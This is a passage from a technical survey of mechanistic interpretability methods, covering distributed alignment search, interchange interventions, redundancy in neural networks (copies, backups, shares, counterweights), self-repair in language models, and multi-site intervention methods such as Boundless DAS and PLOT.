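Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which got half of the equality answers right. The IIA stayed at chance when the hidden layer was small, but rose when it was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They interpret this to mean that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". The results from small networks support this, but those from large networks show that a search through enough dimensions can find directions that produce the predicted outputs even in a network that was never trained on the task.

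This matters more in language models, where activation vectors have thousands of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied an extension of DAS to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The task was to say whether a price lies between two bounds. At one site, the alignment scored 0.83 with the learned rotation and 0.53 with a random one.

They also trained alignments on a model of the same size with random weights. These scored up to 69%, close to the 66% from always guessing the most common answer, and fell to 0% when the researchers varied the inputs and instructions. The alignments in Alpaca largely kept their accuracy under such changes. Transfer to new inputs is therefore better evidence than a high score alone, but it is not conclusive. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that matching the high-level model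 under intervention is necessary but not sufficient, even when the map is a rotation.

### Two copies on one diagonal

Rotation also changes how redundant copies look. In the OR network from the previous section, the neurons A and B both copy the input X, and the output is A OR B. To allow values between 0 and 1, suppose the network outputs 1 when A + B exceeds 0.5. Rotating the plane of A and B by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

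D = (A + B)/√2 and E = (A − B)/√2.

When X is 0, both coordinates are 0. When X is 1, D is 1.41 and E is still 0. The diagonal coordinate D therefore contains the value of X. E measures how far the two copies differ, and they are equal on every input.

Exchanging A alone failed when the base was X = 1 and the source was X = 0. For the same pair, exchanging D sets D to 0, and rotating back gives A = 0 and B = 0, so the output becomes 0, as the model predicts. The outputs for the other three pairs also match the model's predictions, so exchanging D alone gives an IIA of 100%. It also gives 100% in the more demanding network with a second input W and output (A OR B) AND C, because exchanging D does not change the neuron C, which copies W.

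The two copies therefore refute the localist claim that A alone carries X, but not the single-subspace claim, because a line through the plane carries X. The conjunction network has no redundancy, and a line carries p there too. DAS can score 100% with one dimension in both cases, so the experimenter cannot tell from the score whether a variable is redundant, and has to change one neuron at a time to find out.

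Such an experiment puts the OR network in a state that no input produces. If X is 1 and the experimenter sets A to 0, D falls to 0.71, halfway between its two normal values, and E moves from 0, the only value it normally takes, to −0.71. This is the mixed setting (0, 1) from the previous section, described in new coordinates.

DAS may not find the exact diagonal, because with the threshold at 0.5, exchanging the coordinate along any line between 15 and 75 degrees from the A axis gives the right output for all four pairs. At 30 degrees, with X = 1 as the base and X = 0 as the source, the exchange leaves A at −0.18 and B at 0.32. Their sum is low enough to give an output of 0, although neither neuron takes such a value on any input. A direction closer to the A axis is therefore not evidence that A is the more important copy.

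The diagonal exists only because A and B belong to the same activation vector. If the copies are at two token positions, as in the doubled network, no rotation within one position's vector can include both. Joining the vectors into one would solve this in principle, but the number of entries in the rotation matrix grows with the square of the vector's length. A 512-dimensional vector needs a matrix of about 262,000 entries, and joining ten such vectors needs a hundred times as many. Geiger and colleagues suggest learning only the directions to exchange instead of the full rotation. For a two-dimensional subspace of a 512-dimensional space, this takes about 1,024 numbers.

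### What the researcher has to choose

DAS automates the choice of rotation and leaves three other choices open: the hypothesis, the site and the dimension.

The *hypothesis* is the high-level model. DAS searches for an alignment to one given model, whereas *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points to other methods that search for the high-level model itself. A network's correct answers don't show which high-level model it implements, because different models can solve the same task. Wu and colleagues tested four that would all solve Alpaca's price task. The model with a variable for whether the price is above the lower bound reached 0.90, and the one with a variable for each bound reached 0.86. The model that uses the midpoint of the range reached only 0.70, and the one that treats the range as a single variable reached 0.72. These results are evidence that Alpaca checks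 the bounds, but only relative to the alternatives the researchers tested.

A middling IIA can mean that the hypothesis lacks a variable. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to compute (o₁ AND o₂) OR o₃, where each oᵢ stands for whether two tokens match or differ. Their first high-level model had only one variable, the final answer, and DAS found a site with an IIA of about 0.78. They then grouped the inputs by which ones they could interchange without error.

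Two groups emerged: one in which o₁ AND o₂ was always False, so the answer depended only on o₃, and one in which o₁ AND o₂ was always True. Exchanges worked well within each group but poorly between them, which suggested that o₁ AND o₂ was the missing variable. After Li and colleagues added it to the high-level model, DAS found a nearly perfect alignment for it at another site.

Researchers usually have to search for the *site*. In *MIB*, DAS performed best among the methods tested for locating variables, but it still relied on a search through every layer at a few hand-picked token positions. Sun and colleagues train a second network to choose the positions. When the variable is a city's country, this network pairs the last token of "Vienna" in one text with "Paris" in another, and the exchange makes the language model place Vienna in France. They warn that such a powerful search tool might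 add information to the model instead of revealing what is already there.

High scores at several sites do not by themselves show redundancy. In Alpaca, Wu and colleagues found the results of the bound checks at a position shortly after the price, around layer 10, and later at the final token, just before the answer. They concluded that the model copies the values from the earlier position to the later one. If the answer depends on the earlier position only through the final token, the two sites are stages of one route. Distinguishing a single route from independent copies requires intervening at both sites together.

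A failed search is also weak evidence that a variable is absent. The researcher may have chosen the wrong site, gradient descent may have stopped at a poor solution, or the network may encode the variable non-linearly. The last possibility matters in practice, since *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results in locating variables.

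The *dimension* is the number of rotated coordinates to exchange for each variable. If it is too small, part of the variable may keep its base value, and if it is too large, the exchange may also bring over other variables. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) notes that standard DAS requires a manual search over this number, which could take 1,024 separate runs for a 1,024-dimensional vector.

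Boundless DAS, the extension that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca, learns the subspace's dimension together with the rotation. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the source's value to use. Training gradually pushes each weight toward 0 or 1, until every coordinate comes entirely from the base or entirely from the source. Each variable needed only 5 to 10% of the space in the successful runs, while the subspace shrank to nothing in the others.

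## Copies, backups, shares and counterweights

To find out whether a network holds a variable more than once, researchers usually start by ablating one component. If this does less damage than they expected, they often conclude that the network is redundant. But four different arrangements can lead to that conclusion:

- *Copies* hold the same value at the same time, and each is enough to produce the effect.
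- A *backup* takes effect only when an experimenter removes another carrier.
- *Shares* each add part of the total effect.
- A *counterweight* opposes another carrier in normal running. Removing that carrier also removes the opposition, so the loss is smaller than the carrier's own contribution.

### Three tests on four small networks

Three experiments distinguish these arrangements: removing one carrier, removing all of them, and injecting one carrier's value into a run where it would normally be absent. Each network below has an input X, which is 0 or 1, and two carriers, A and B.

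- Copies: A = X, B = X, output = A OR B.
- Backup: A = X, B = X AND NOT A, output = A OR B.
- Shares: A = 0.5X, B = 0.5X, output = A + B.
- Counterweight: A = X, B = −0.4A, output = A + B.

In a removal, X is 1 and the experimenter sets a carrier to 0. In an injection, X is 0 and the experimenter gives a carrier the value it has when X is 1. The rest of the network runs as usual.

| Arrangement | Intact output (X = 1) | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both | Inject A | Inject B |
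|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shares | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Counterweight | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

Whether the two carriers are copies or one is a backup for the other, removing just one changes nothing. Removing both shows that they matter, but only injecting B tells a copy from a backup. Injecting B alone produces the effect if B is a copy, but does nothing if B is a backup, because a backup's normal value is 0.

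The result also depends on what the experimenter measures. Suppose the network with shares answers True when A + B exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.25, either share is enough to produce True, so the two behave like copies, but if it is 0.75, both are required.

### A backup and a counterweight in detail

If the high-level model again has one variable V, with V = X and output = V, interchange interventions give the following scores for the backup network.

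- With A alone in the cell, the IIA is 75%. The exchange fails when the base has X = 1 and the source has X = 0, because A becomes 0, B then becomes 1, and the output stays at 1.
- With B alone, it is 50%. B is 0 on every input, so the exchange changes nothing, and the output is right only when base and source agree.
- With both, it is 100%, because the experimenter now holds B at 0 while changing A.

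A also scored 75% in the OR network with two copies, so one cannot tell a copy from a backup by this score. B never varies in normal running, so a probe on B could not recover X, and a search for components that carry X in the intact network would leave B out. But B still belongs in the cell, because the exchange fails unless the experimenter holds it fixed.

In the counterweight network, A adds 1 and B subtracts 0.4, so the output is 0.6 when X is 1. If the experimenter removes A, B also goes to 0 and the output falls to 0. The output drops by 0.6 instead of 1, even though no other component has switched on. If the experimenter holds B at −0.4 while removing A, the output falls from 0.6 to −0.4, a drop equal to A's full contribution of 1.

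A backup can also work gradually, which makes it easy to confuse with a counterweight. Let B = 0.4(X − A), with A = X and output = A + B as before. B is 0 on every input while A is intact. When X is 1, removing A lowers the output from 1 to 0.4, again a drop of 0.6. In both networks, B rises by 0.4 as A falls from 1 to 0. But B starts at −0.4 in the counterweight network and at 0 in the gradual backup network, so removing B alone raises the output in the first and has no effect in the second.

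### Overdetermination, preemption and logic gates

Philosophers of causation have long discussed effects with more than one sufficient cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies their distinctions to neural networks, using a standard example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once, either one alone would have broken the bottle. This is called overdetermination, and it corresponds to copies. If Suzy's rock hits first, Billy's has no effect, but it would have broken the bottle if Suzy had not thrown. This is called preemption, and it corresponds to a backup.

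Mueller argues that researchers who remove components one at a time will systematically miss overdetermining causes. With preemption, he expects them to find the active cause by ablating it, and the dormant cause only after removing the active one. But in the backup network, removing the active cause, A, leaves the output at 1, so ablation misses A unless the backup is incomplete or the experimenter holds the backup fixed. Mueller recommends injecting activations as well as removing them, and injecting A does reveal it in both the copies and the backup network.

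Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, turn the distinction into a method for sorting the connections between components. They describe a component's inputs as forming one of three logic gates:

- An OR gate works as long as any one input remains, as with copies.
- An AND gate needs all its inputs, so it involves no redundancy.
- An ADDER gate sums its inputs, as with shares. In their toy version, two inputs of 1 and 1.5 give 2.5 together, and removing either one takes away exactly its own part.

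To tell the gates apart, they combine two interventions. In noising, they run the network on a normal text and replace a connection's value with the one from an altered text. This misses OR gates, because the other input keeps the gate on. In denoising, they run the network on the altered text and restore a connection's normal value. Denoising misses AND gates. They therefore label a connection OR if only denoising finds it, AND if only noising finds it, and ADDER if both do.

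Chen and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The main task was indirect object identification, where the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing one OR connection had little effect on the model's predictions. Removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two, but removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. The OR result is weak confirmation, however, because they had selected those connections partly for having little effect under noising.

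The proportions of the gates depended on the search method. A greedy search, which tests connections in turn and discards those with little effect, found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. A gradient-based estimate and a method that learns which connections to keep both found far fewer OR connections, and the learning method also found few AND connections. These figures therefore do not show how common redundancy is in the model. ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output, which fits Mueller's observation that causes in networks usually add together.

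The inputs to an OR gate almost always came from heads with the same function, as copies would. Chen and colleagues also replaced single connections instead of whole components, which helps tell copies from backups. In the backup network, cutting only the connection from A to the output leaves A's connection to B in place, so B stays at 0 and the output falls to 0. A backup of this kind would therefore not show up as an OR gate. But the sorting mislabels some ADDER connections as AND or OR unless the noising and denoising searches keep equal numbers of connections.

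### From backup heads to self-repair

The best-known backups come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the earlier study that identified the functions of these heads. It traced how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object and found three "name mover" heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. Here 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both counts starting from zero. Two "negative name movers", 10.7 and 11.10, lower the score of the name they attend to. The researchers measured performance by the difference between the two names' logits, which are the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities.

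Wang and colleagues then replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages taken over sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had become the main contributors, and the researchers called the eight strongest with no other known role "backup name movers". Four of these behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, one favored the wrong name, and one wrote negatively.

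Backups were not the only reason the drop was as small as 5%. The negative name movers, which act as counterweights, also opposed the correct name less after the removal, and the effect of one of them, head 10.7, even turned positive. Some of the "backups" may also have been small shares that grew, since Wang and colleagues report that the heads that became the main contributors had already helped slightly before the removal.

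Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which favors networks that can work without them. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They ablated one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. On one prompt, for example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct answer. They named the effect after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace severed ones.

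McGrath and colleagues also found that late MLP blocks normally lowered the score of the model's preferred word, and lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. To distinguish the two responses, they use a toy model with output y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. In "erasure", f = −x. In "self-repair", f is 0 while x has its normal value and becomes u as soon as x changes. Setting x to 0 leaves y unchanged in both cases, at 0 in erasure and at u in self-repair, but only in self-repair does f switch on. Erasure is a counterweight that cancels its target completely. When they ablated attention layer 23 of 32, almost the entire response came from the MLP blocks that had been opposing the answer, so the Hydra effect at that depth was mostly the loss of a counterweight.

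In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied ordinary text instead of selected tasks, and individual heads instead of whole layers. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to that logit. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the ablation improved the prediction.

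Part of it came from layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often shrinks the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. For instance, suppose the correct token's logit is 10 and the head contributes 0.5 of that. Removing the head leaves 9.5, and if the rescaling amplifies the stream by 2%, the logit rises to 9.69. The net loss is 0.31 rather than 0.5, even though no other component has compensated. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they advise against treating this as a precise figure.

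Another part of the self-repair came from a few neurons in later MLP blocks, which act as counterweights. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the first lowers the logit by only 0.3x, so by their measure the self-repair is 0.7x. Different neurons mattered on different prompts. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens studied. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

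### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that later components respond to a signal in fixed proportion, with or without an ablation. A single ablation cannot test this, because a component that switches on only after an ablation can end up at the same value as one that always responds in proportion. They therefore vary the signal in steps.

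The researchers tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, and every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact. Much of the verdict depended on one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models, which the researchers call the core. Replacing the core neurons' values with those from the partner statement reduced the total effect on the verdict by between 52.7% and 56.6%.

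The *dose*, λ, measures how much of the core's normal signal remains. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the partner's value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between, so it no longer distinguishes true from false. Setting the core to any value v gives the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint of its two values and Δ is the partner's value minus the normal one. Suppose the core is 3 on a statement and 1 on its partner. Setting it to 0, as many ablations do, gives a dose of −2, which goes well past full reversal. If the two values are 1 and −1, the same ablation gives a dose of exactly 0. One ablation method therefore delivers different doses on different prompts, which could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw.

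Next, Ahmad and colleagues chose directions in the models' heads and MLP blocks, many of them single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. They measured each direction's contribution by giving it the value it takes on the partner statement and recording how far the margin for the correct answer fell. They repeated this at different doses of the core. A component that switches on should stay at its normal level until some dose and then rise, while one that responds in proportion should follow a straight line,

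E(λ) = own + γλ.

E is the direction's contribution to the correct answer, γ is the slope, and "own" is what remains at dose 0.

Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of these had negative slopes, so their contributions rose as the core's signal fell. The other 16, which Ahmad and colleagues call relays, had positive slopes and weakened along with the core. The researchers fitted the lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at these new doses, depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for directions whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, though the sign of a slope could not be determined from the weights.

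The researchers call every direction with a negative slope a counterweight. Their definition is broader than the one used here because it also includes the gradual backup described earlier. They report lines for one neuron in each of four models. All four neurons pushed against the correct answer in the intact model, and did so less strongly at dose 0. In Gemma, for example, neuron 7088 in layer 38 lowered the margin on true statements by about 1.06 normally and by 0.33 at dose 0. Removing the core's signal weakened this neuron's effect but did not reverse it, so the neuron is also a counterweight in the narrower sense.

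Ahmad and colleagues state several limits. They tested the four large models on only one task, measured at a single token, and chose directions with recognizable vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere. The linear fit holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and the response levels off outside that range. Even within it, a slightly curved line fits the test doses better. The results are therefore evidence against sharp switches in the directions that follow the law, but they do not prove that the response is exactly linear. They also do not show what would happen if the core were removed entirely, because the dose changes only what differs between the two statements.

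### Which backups remain?

Ahmad and colleagues also applied the method to the heads of GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues had identified, using the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Ten of these heads lie in later layers, where the core can affect them, and seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. The negative name mover 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, −0.886. The other negative name mover, 11.10, had a curved response that became linear once the researchers controlled 10.7 together with the core.

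For the eight heads that Wang and colleagues called backups, the results were as follows.

| Head | Slope | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.127 | Follows the law |
| 10.2 | −0.084 | Follows the law |
| 11.9 | −0.018 | Follows the law |
| 10.10 | −0.018 | Follows the law |
| 10.6 | −0.012 | No reliable response |
| 10.1 | −0.004 | No reliable response |
| 9.0 | – | In the core's own layer, so out of reach |
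| 9.7 | – | In the core's own layer, so out of reach |

So four of the eight heads are no longer examples of heads that stay inactive until an ablation activates them. The experiment does not explain the other four. Ahmad and colleagues also list head 11.6, which is not among the eight, as a backup that follows the law. The count also depends on the choice of reference values. Under the convention the researchers used for the larger models, all ten reachable heads pass the test, although the predictions are less accurate.

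It is less clear that the four reclassified heads are counterweights in the narrower sense. The name mover 10.0 also has a negative slope (−0.055), but it is one of the three heads that contribute most to the correct name. It is a share that grows as the other name movers weaken. Some of the supposed backups may be similar, since they seem to have helped slightly before the ablation. However, Wang and colleagues measured the heads' direct effects on the output, whereas Ahmad and colleagues also included effects through later components.

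Rushing and Nanda give another reason to keep the idea of backups. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to move names. They suggest that the name movers respond to a signal that a name is needed and then remove that signal, so later heads do not act on it. This would be preemption, but it could be gradual. If the name movers remove the signal in proportion to their own output, the later heads would also follow a line with a negative slope.

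### Has anyone found simultaneous copies?

When Mueller wrote in 2024, no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The known cases were either preemption or shares whose separate effects an experimenter could detect. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found OR gates that are consistent with copies, but they did not show that each input to a gate would be enough on its own.

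*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports similar evidence from a language model with specially built logical units. Disabling one unit that tracks a grammatical distinction hardly changed the predictions, while disabling a whole block did more damage than expected from the separate effects. The paper's explanation is that training spreads each feature over many carriers, so the right test is to remove the feature's direction from all of them at once. But many small shares could produce the same pattern if the output changes little until most of them are gone.

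*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest case in a standard language model. The researchers found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model prefer words beginning with a vowel after "an". Each neuron is in a different layer, from layer 2 to layer 14. On 100 prompts, the researchers disabled the other MLP neurons in those layers, apart from four that matter for many kinds of text, and then tried all 64 combinations of keeping or disabling the six. They measured the damage by KL divergence, which is 0 when the predicted probabilities do not change.

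| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| None | 4.56 |

Removing all six neurons destroys the behavior, but removing any one has almost no effect. The neuron in layer 14 restores most of the behavior alone, yet the other five can replace it almost completely. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting" and describe the contributions as unequal and partly substitutable. But in another group, which copies words from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

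The six neurons are not strict copies, because even the strongest leaves a noticeable gap when it acts alone. They might be shares that look like copies because of how their effect is measured. If a few neurons already put vowel words far ahead, a further push barely changes the probabilities, just as either share was enough when the threshold was 0.25. The neurons are also in successive layers, so a later one could become more active after the researchers remove an earlier one, as a backup would. To rule this out, an experimenter could record the later neurons' activations in the intact model and hold them at those values while removing the earlier neuron. If the model still made the same prediction, the remaining neurons must already have been carrying enough of the signal.

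## Intervening on several heads, layers and positions together

The six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B prefer words beginning with a vowel lie in six different layers. If an experimenter changes the neuron in layer 2, any of the other five may change too, because the model computes them later. Neurons in the same layer do not pose this problem, because the experimenter sets them all at once.

### Setting every member of a cell

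When a cell spans several layers, an interchange intervention on it has four steps:

1. Run the source input and record the value of every member of the cell.
2. Start the base run and replace the earliest members with their recorded values.
3. Let the run continue to the next member. The network computes a value for it from the altered activations. Discard that value and insert the recorded one.
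4. Repeat until the last member.

Without the third step, the network would recompute the later members from whatever still holds the base value, as the backup B does when an experimenter changes only A. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) defines interventions on sets of variables this way, so a later member no longer depends on an earlier one.

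For the same reason, a joint exchange cannot show whether components are copies or successive stages of one route. If A affects the output only through B, exchanging both gives the same result as exchanging B alone. The experimenter can check by exchanging A while holding B at its base value. If the output still changes on some pairs, A has another route. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) use a test of this kind to find which attention head passes on a neuron's signal. They change the neuron, then change it again while holding fixed what one head reads from that position. The part of the effect that disappears must have gone through that head.

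### One rotation per layer

When two copies of a concept lie in one activation vector, a rotation can combine them into a single coordinate. The usual definition of an alignment does not allow this for copies in different layers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines the alignment map as a separate reversible function for each layer and concatenates the results. The map must respect the order in which the network computes its activations, which a rotation mixing two layers would violate.

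Suppose A is in layer 5 and B is in layer 9, and we try to use D and E, the sum and difference coordinates from the OR network. To change D without changing E, we would have to change A and B by the same amount. But when the run reaches layer 5, B has not been computed yet, so neither have D and E. By the time B is computed, layers 6 to 8 have already used the old value of A. If B depends on A, changing A also changes B, so D and E are not separate quantities that we could set one at a time.

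If a variable is carried in layers 5 and 9, its cell therefore contains one subspace from each layer. A single subspace in a later layer may still carry the variable if both carriers have written to the residual stream at the same position.

Positions within a layer are easier to combine, because the network computes them all before it computes the next layer. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and used DAS to learn a single 256-dimensional subspace across all six token positions of a layer (6 × 768 = 4,608 dimensions). Up to layer 4, they could locate each of the three numbers separately. The fit of causal models that represent the numbers separately then declined gradually, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total.

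But the high-level model with the total as its intermediate variable scored perfectly at every layer, even those where the network had not yet added anything, because exchanging all three numbers also exchanges their sum. A subspace that spans every position can therefore appear to encode a variable that the network has not computed.

### Complete and partial cuts

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz give conditions under which an exchange is certain to reach every copy. They call a site a *cut* if the output depends on the input only through the activations there, apart from things that are the same in both runs, such as the weights. A cut is *complete* in either of two cases:

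- It contains the residual stream at every position of one layer, and the base and source inputs have the same length, with matching positions.
- It is the *readout*, which is the last layer's output at the last position.

A *partial cut* contains only some positions of a layer, while the output also depends on the others.

Whole-state patching at a complete cut reproduces the source run's output exactly, because the later layers receive the same activations as in the source run. The number of copies and backups makes no difference, since carriers before the cut can affect the output only through the stream at the cut, and the network computes all later carriers from that stream. Patching the outputs of all the heads in a layer does not guarantee an exact match, because the stream carries earlier contributions past them. Whole-state patching also transfers every other variable, so it does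 not locate anything.

When an intervention replaces only some of the activations that carry a concept, the result also depends on the ones left unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz use two versions of a film review that differ in an adjective and a verb, and measure how strongly Qwen2.5-0.5B prefers "terrible" to "great". Exchanging the layer 2 activations at either word alone shifts this preference about half as much as exchanging the whole layer, because the activations at the other word keep their original values.

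The two words behave like parts of one variable, the sentiment of the review, but they agree only because each pair changes both words. A reviewer could combine a favorable adjective with an unfavorable verb, and exchanging one word creates roughly the state that such a review would produce. A high-level model with a separate variable for each word would therefore describe the film-review case more fully. The OR network is different because no input could make its two copies disagree.

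A partial exchange can also produce more than the full effect. In Pythia-410m, exchanging the adjective and verb positions together produced 120.3% of the full effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. If the effects of different positions roughly add up, the other positions contribute about −20%, partly offsetting the effect of these two. Of the seven models tested, only Pythia-410m exceeded 100%.

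### A copy in the remainder

Intervening at every position does not help if the experimenter exchanges only a subspace at each. Suppose a layer has two positions with two coordinates each. The first holds (X, 0) and the second holds (0, X), so the two copies of X lie along different axes. The output is 1 if either copy exceeds 0.25.

Let the base be X = 1 and the source X = 0. Exchanging the whole layer makes the output 0, as it must. Now suppose the experimenter exchanges one direction, at an angle θ to the first axis, and uses the same direction at both positions. This leaves

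first copy = sin²θ, second copy = cos²θ.

The two remainders add up to 1 at every angle, so at least one is 0.5 or more and the output stays at 1. A search for the best single direction would therefore fail, even though the site is a complete cut. A separate direction for each position would work, as would a two-dimensional subspace.

Tanyel and Ayvaz report that the code of Tigges and colleagues intervenes this way, patching one learned direction for sentiment at every position of a layer. Exchanging the remainder as well is a useful check, because the effects of perpendicular parts add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of the whole. In the example, exchanging either coordinate alone everywhere has no effect, but exchanging both changes the output. Such a difference between the summed effects and the effect of the whole shows that the parts interact, and copies are one possible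 reason.

### Boundless DAS: many sites, one at a time

Researchers seldom know which sites to combine, so they first search for single sites where an intervention works. Wu and colleagues conducted the best-known large search. They studied how Alpaca determines whether a price lies between two bounds, a task it performed with 85% accuracy.

Boundless DAS learns the size of each subspace by moving its boundaries. High-level variable j occupies the rotated coordinates between bⱼ and bⱼ₊₁, and coordinate k receives the weight

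(Mⱼ)ₖ = sigmoid((k − bⱼ)/β) × sigmoid((bⱼ₊₁ − k)/β).

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the weight is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 outside them. As β decreases during training, the weight changes more abruptly at the boundaries.

Gradient descent finds the boundaries, but Wu and colleagues still searched the sites exhaustively. They trained alignments at seven of the 32 layers, for every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. Each rotation matrix had 16.8 million entries. They ran every search from three random starting points and reported the best result.

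The best IIA was 0.90, for the lower-bound variable, which was above Alpaca's own accuracy. An alignment trained with bounds of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars also worked with bounds of 2.51 and 5.51 dollars, scoring 0.95. Scores dropped at tokens 76 to 79, between the two sites where Wu and colleagues found the results of the bound checks.

The search changed only one site at a time, but a high score is still evidence against a strong copy of the variable at another token in the same layer. Those tokens kept their base activations, so a strong copy at one of them should have preserved the base answer on many pairs and lowered the score. A low score is harder to interpret, because a token might carry the variable and still score poorly if a copy elsewhere outweighs the change.

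### PLOT: matching sites by their effects

Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026), in *PLOT*, compare all candidate sites together and can combine sites from different layers. The method works without gradient descent:

1. Exchange each high-level variable on many pairs of inputs and record how the causal model's output changes. Exchange each candidate site in the network and record the same. The list of changes is the variable's or site's *signature*.
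2. Match the signatures by optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving weight from one collection to another at the lowest total cost. The cost here is the squared distance between signatures, so a variable gives most of its weight to sites with similar effects.
3. Keep the K sites with the most weight for each variable, and choose K and an overall strength λ on a separate set of pairs.
4. Measure the IIA on new pairs.

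If the chosen sites lie in one layer, the resulting intervention is

h ← h_b + λ Σⱼ wⱼWⱼ(sⱼ(source) − sⱼ(base)).

Here sⱼ gives the coordinates at site j, Wⱼ maps a change in those coordinates back into the layer's activation vector, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Two equally weighted copies each have wⱼ = 0.5, so λ must be 2 to exchange both completely. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same λ would move one copy 120% of the way and the other 80%, so the intervention is not always an exact exchange. Chang and colleagues note that a high IIA does not by itself establish a constructive abstraction.

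When the sites span several layers, PLOT applies the updates in order, adding each one to the activations produced by the already altered run. Unlike overwriting activations with their source values, this can overshoot. If an earlier update has already moved a later site to its source value, adding the original difference between source and base would push it past that value.

Chang and colleagues tested PLOT on hierarchical equality, on a recurrent network that adds two 4-bit numbers, and on multiple-choice questions answered by Gemma-2-2B. They also used PLOT to choose a layer or time step and then trained DAS only there. The table gives the IIA and running time, and includes the best version of PLOT for each task.

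| Task | PLOT alone | PLOT, then DAS | DAS at every site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality | 0.993 (4 s) | – | 0.997 (184 s) |
| Binary addition | 0.936 (20 s) | 0.991 (15 s) | 0.991 (55 s) |
| Multiple choice | 0.861 (68 min) | 0.875 (25 min) | 0.896 (510 min) |

Combining layers did not improve the multiple-choice results. For the position of the correct answer in the list, PLOT selected 705 dimensions across five layers in one run when it could combine layers, and 141 dimensions in layer 17 when it was restricted to a single layer, selected first. Both versions had an average IIA of 0.764 over five runs. For the letter of the answer, the single-layer version scored 0.958 and the multi-layer version 0.912. All the candidate sites were at the final token, so they may well have been stages of one residual stream rather than separate carriers of the variable.

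PLOT could also miss a backup, because it records the effect of each site alone. Exchanging a backup alone has no effect, so its signature is all zeros.

### The cost of testing sets

There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, about 487,000 triples and nearly 4 trillion sets of eight. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) acknowledges that changing heads one at a time undercounts redundant heads, but says that trying all combinations is intractable. Even the effects of single connections can take too long to measure exactly. *MIB* left out methods that needed more than a week, and cautions that the effects of changing connections separately may not predict what happens when several change together.

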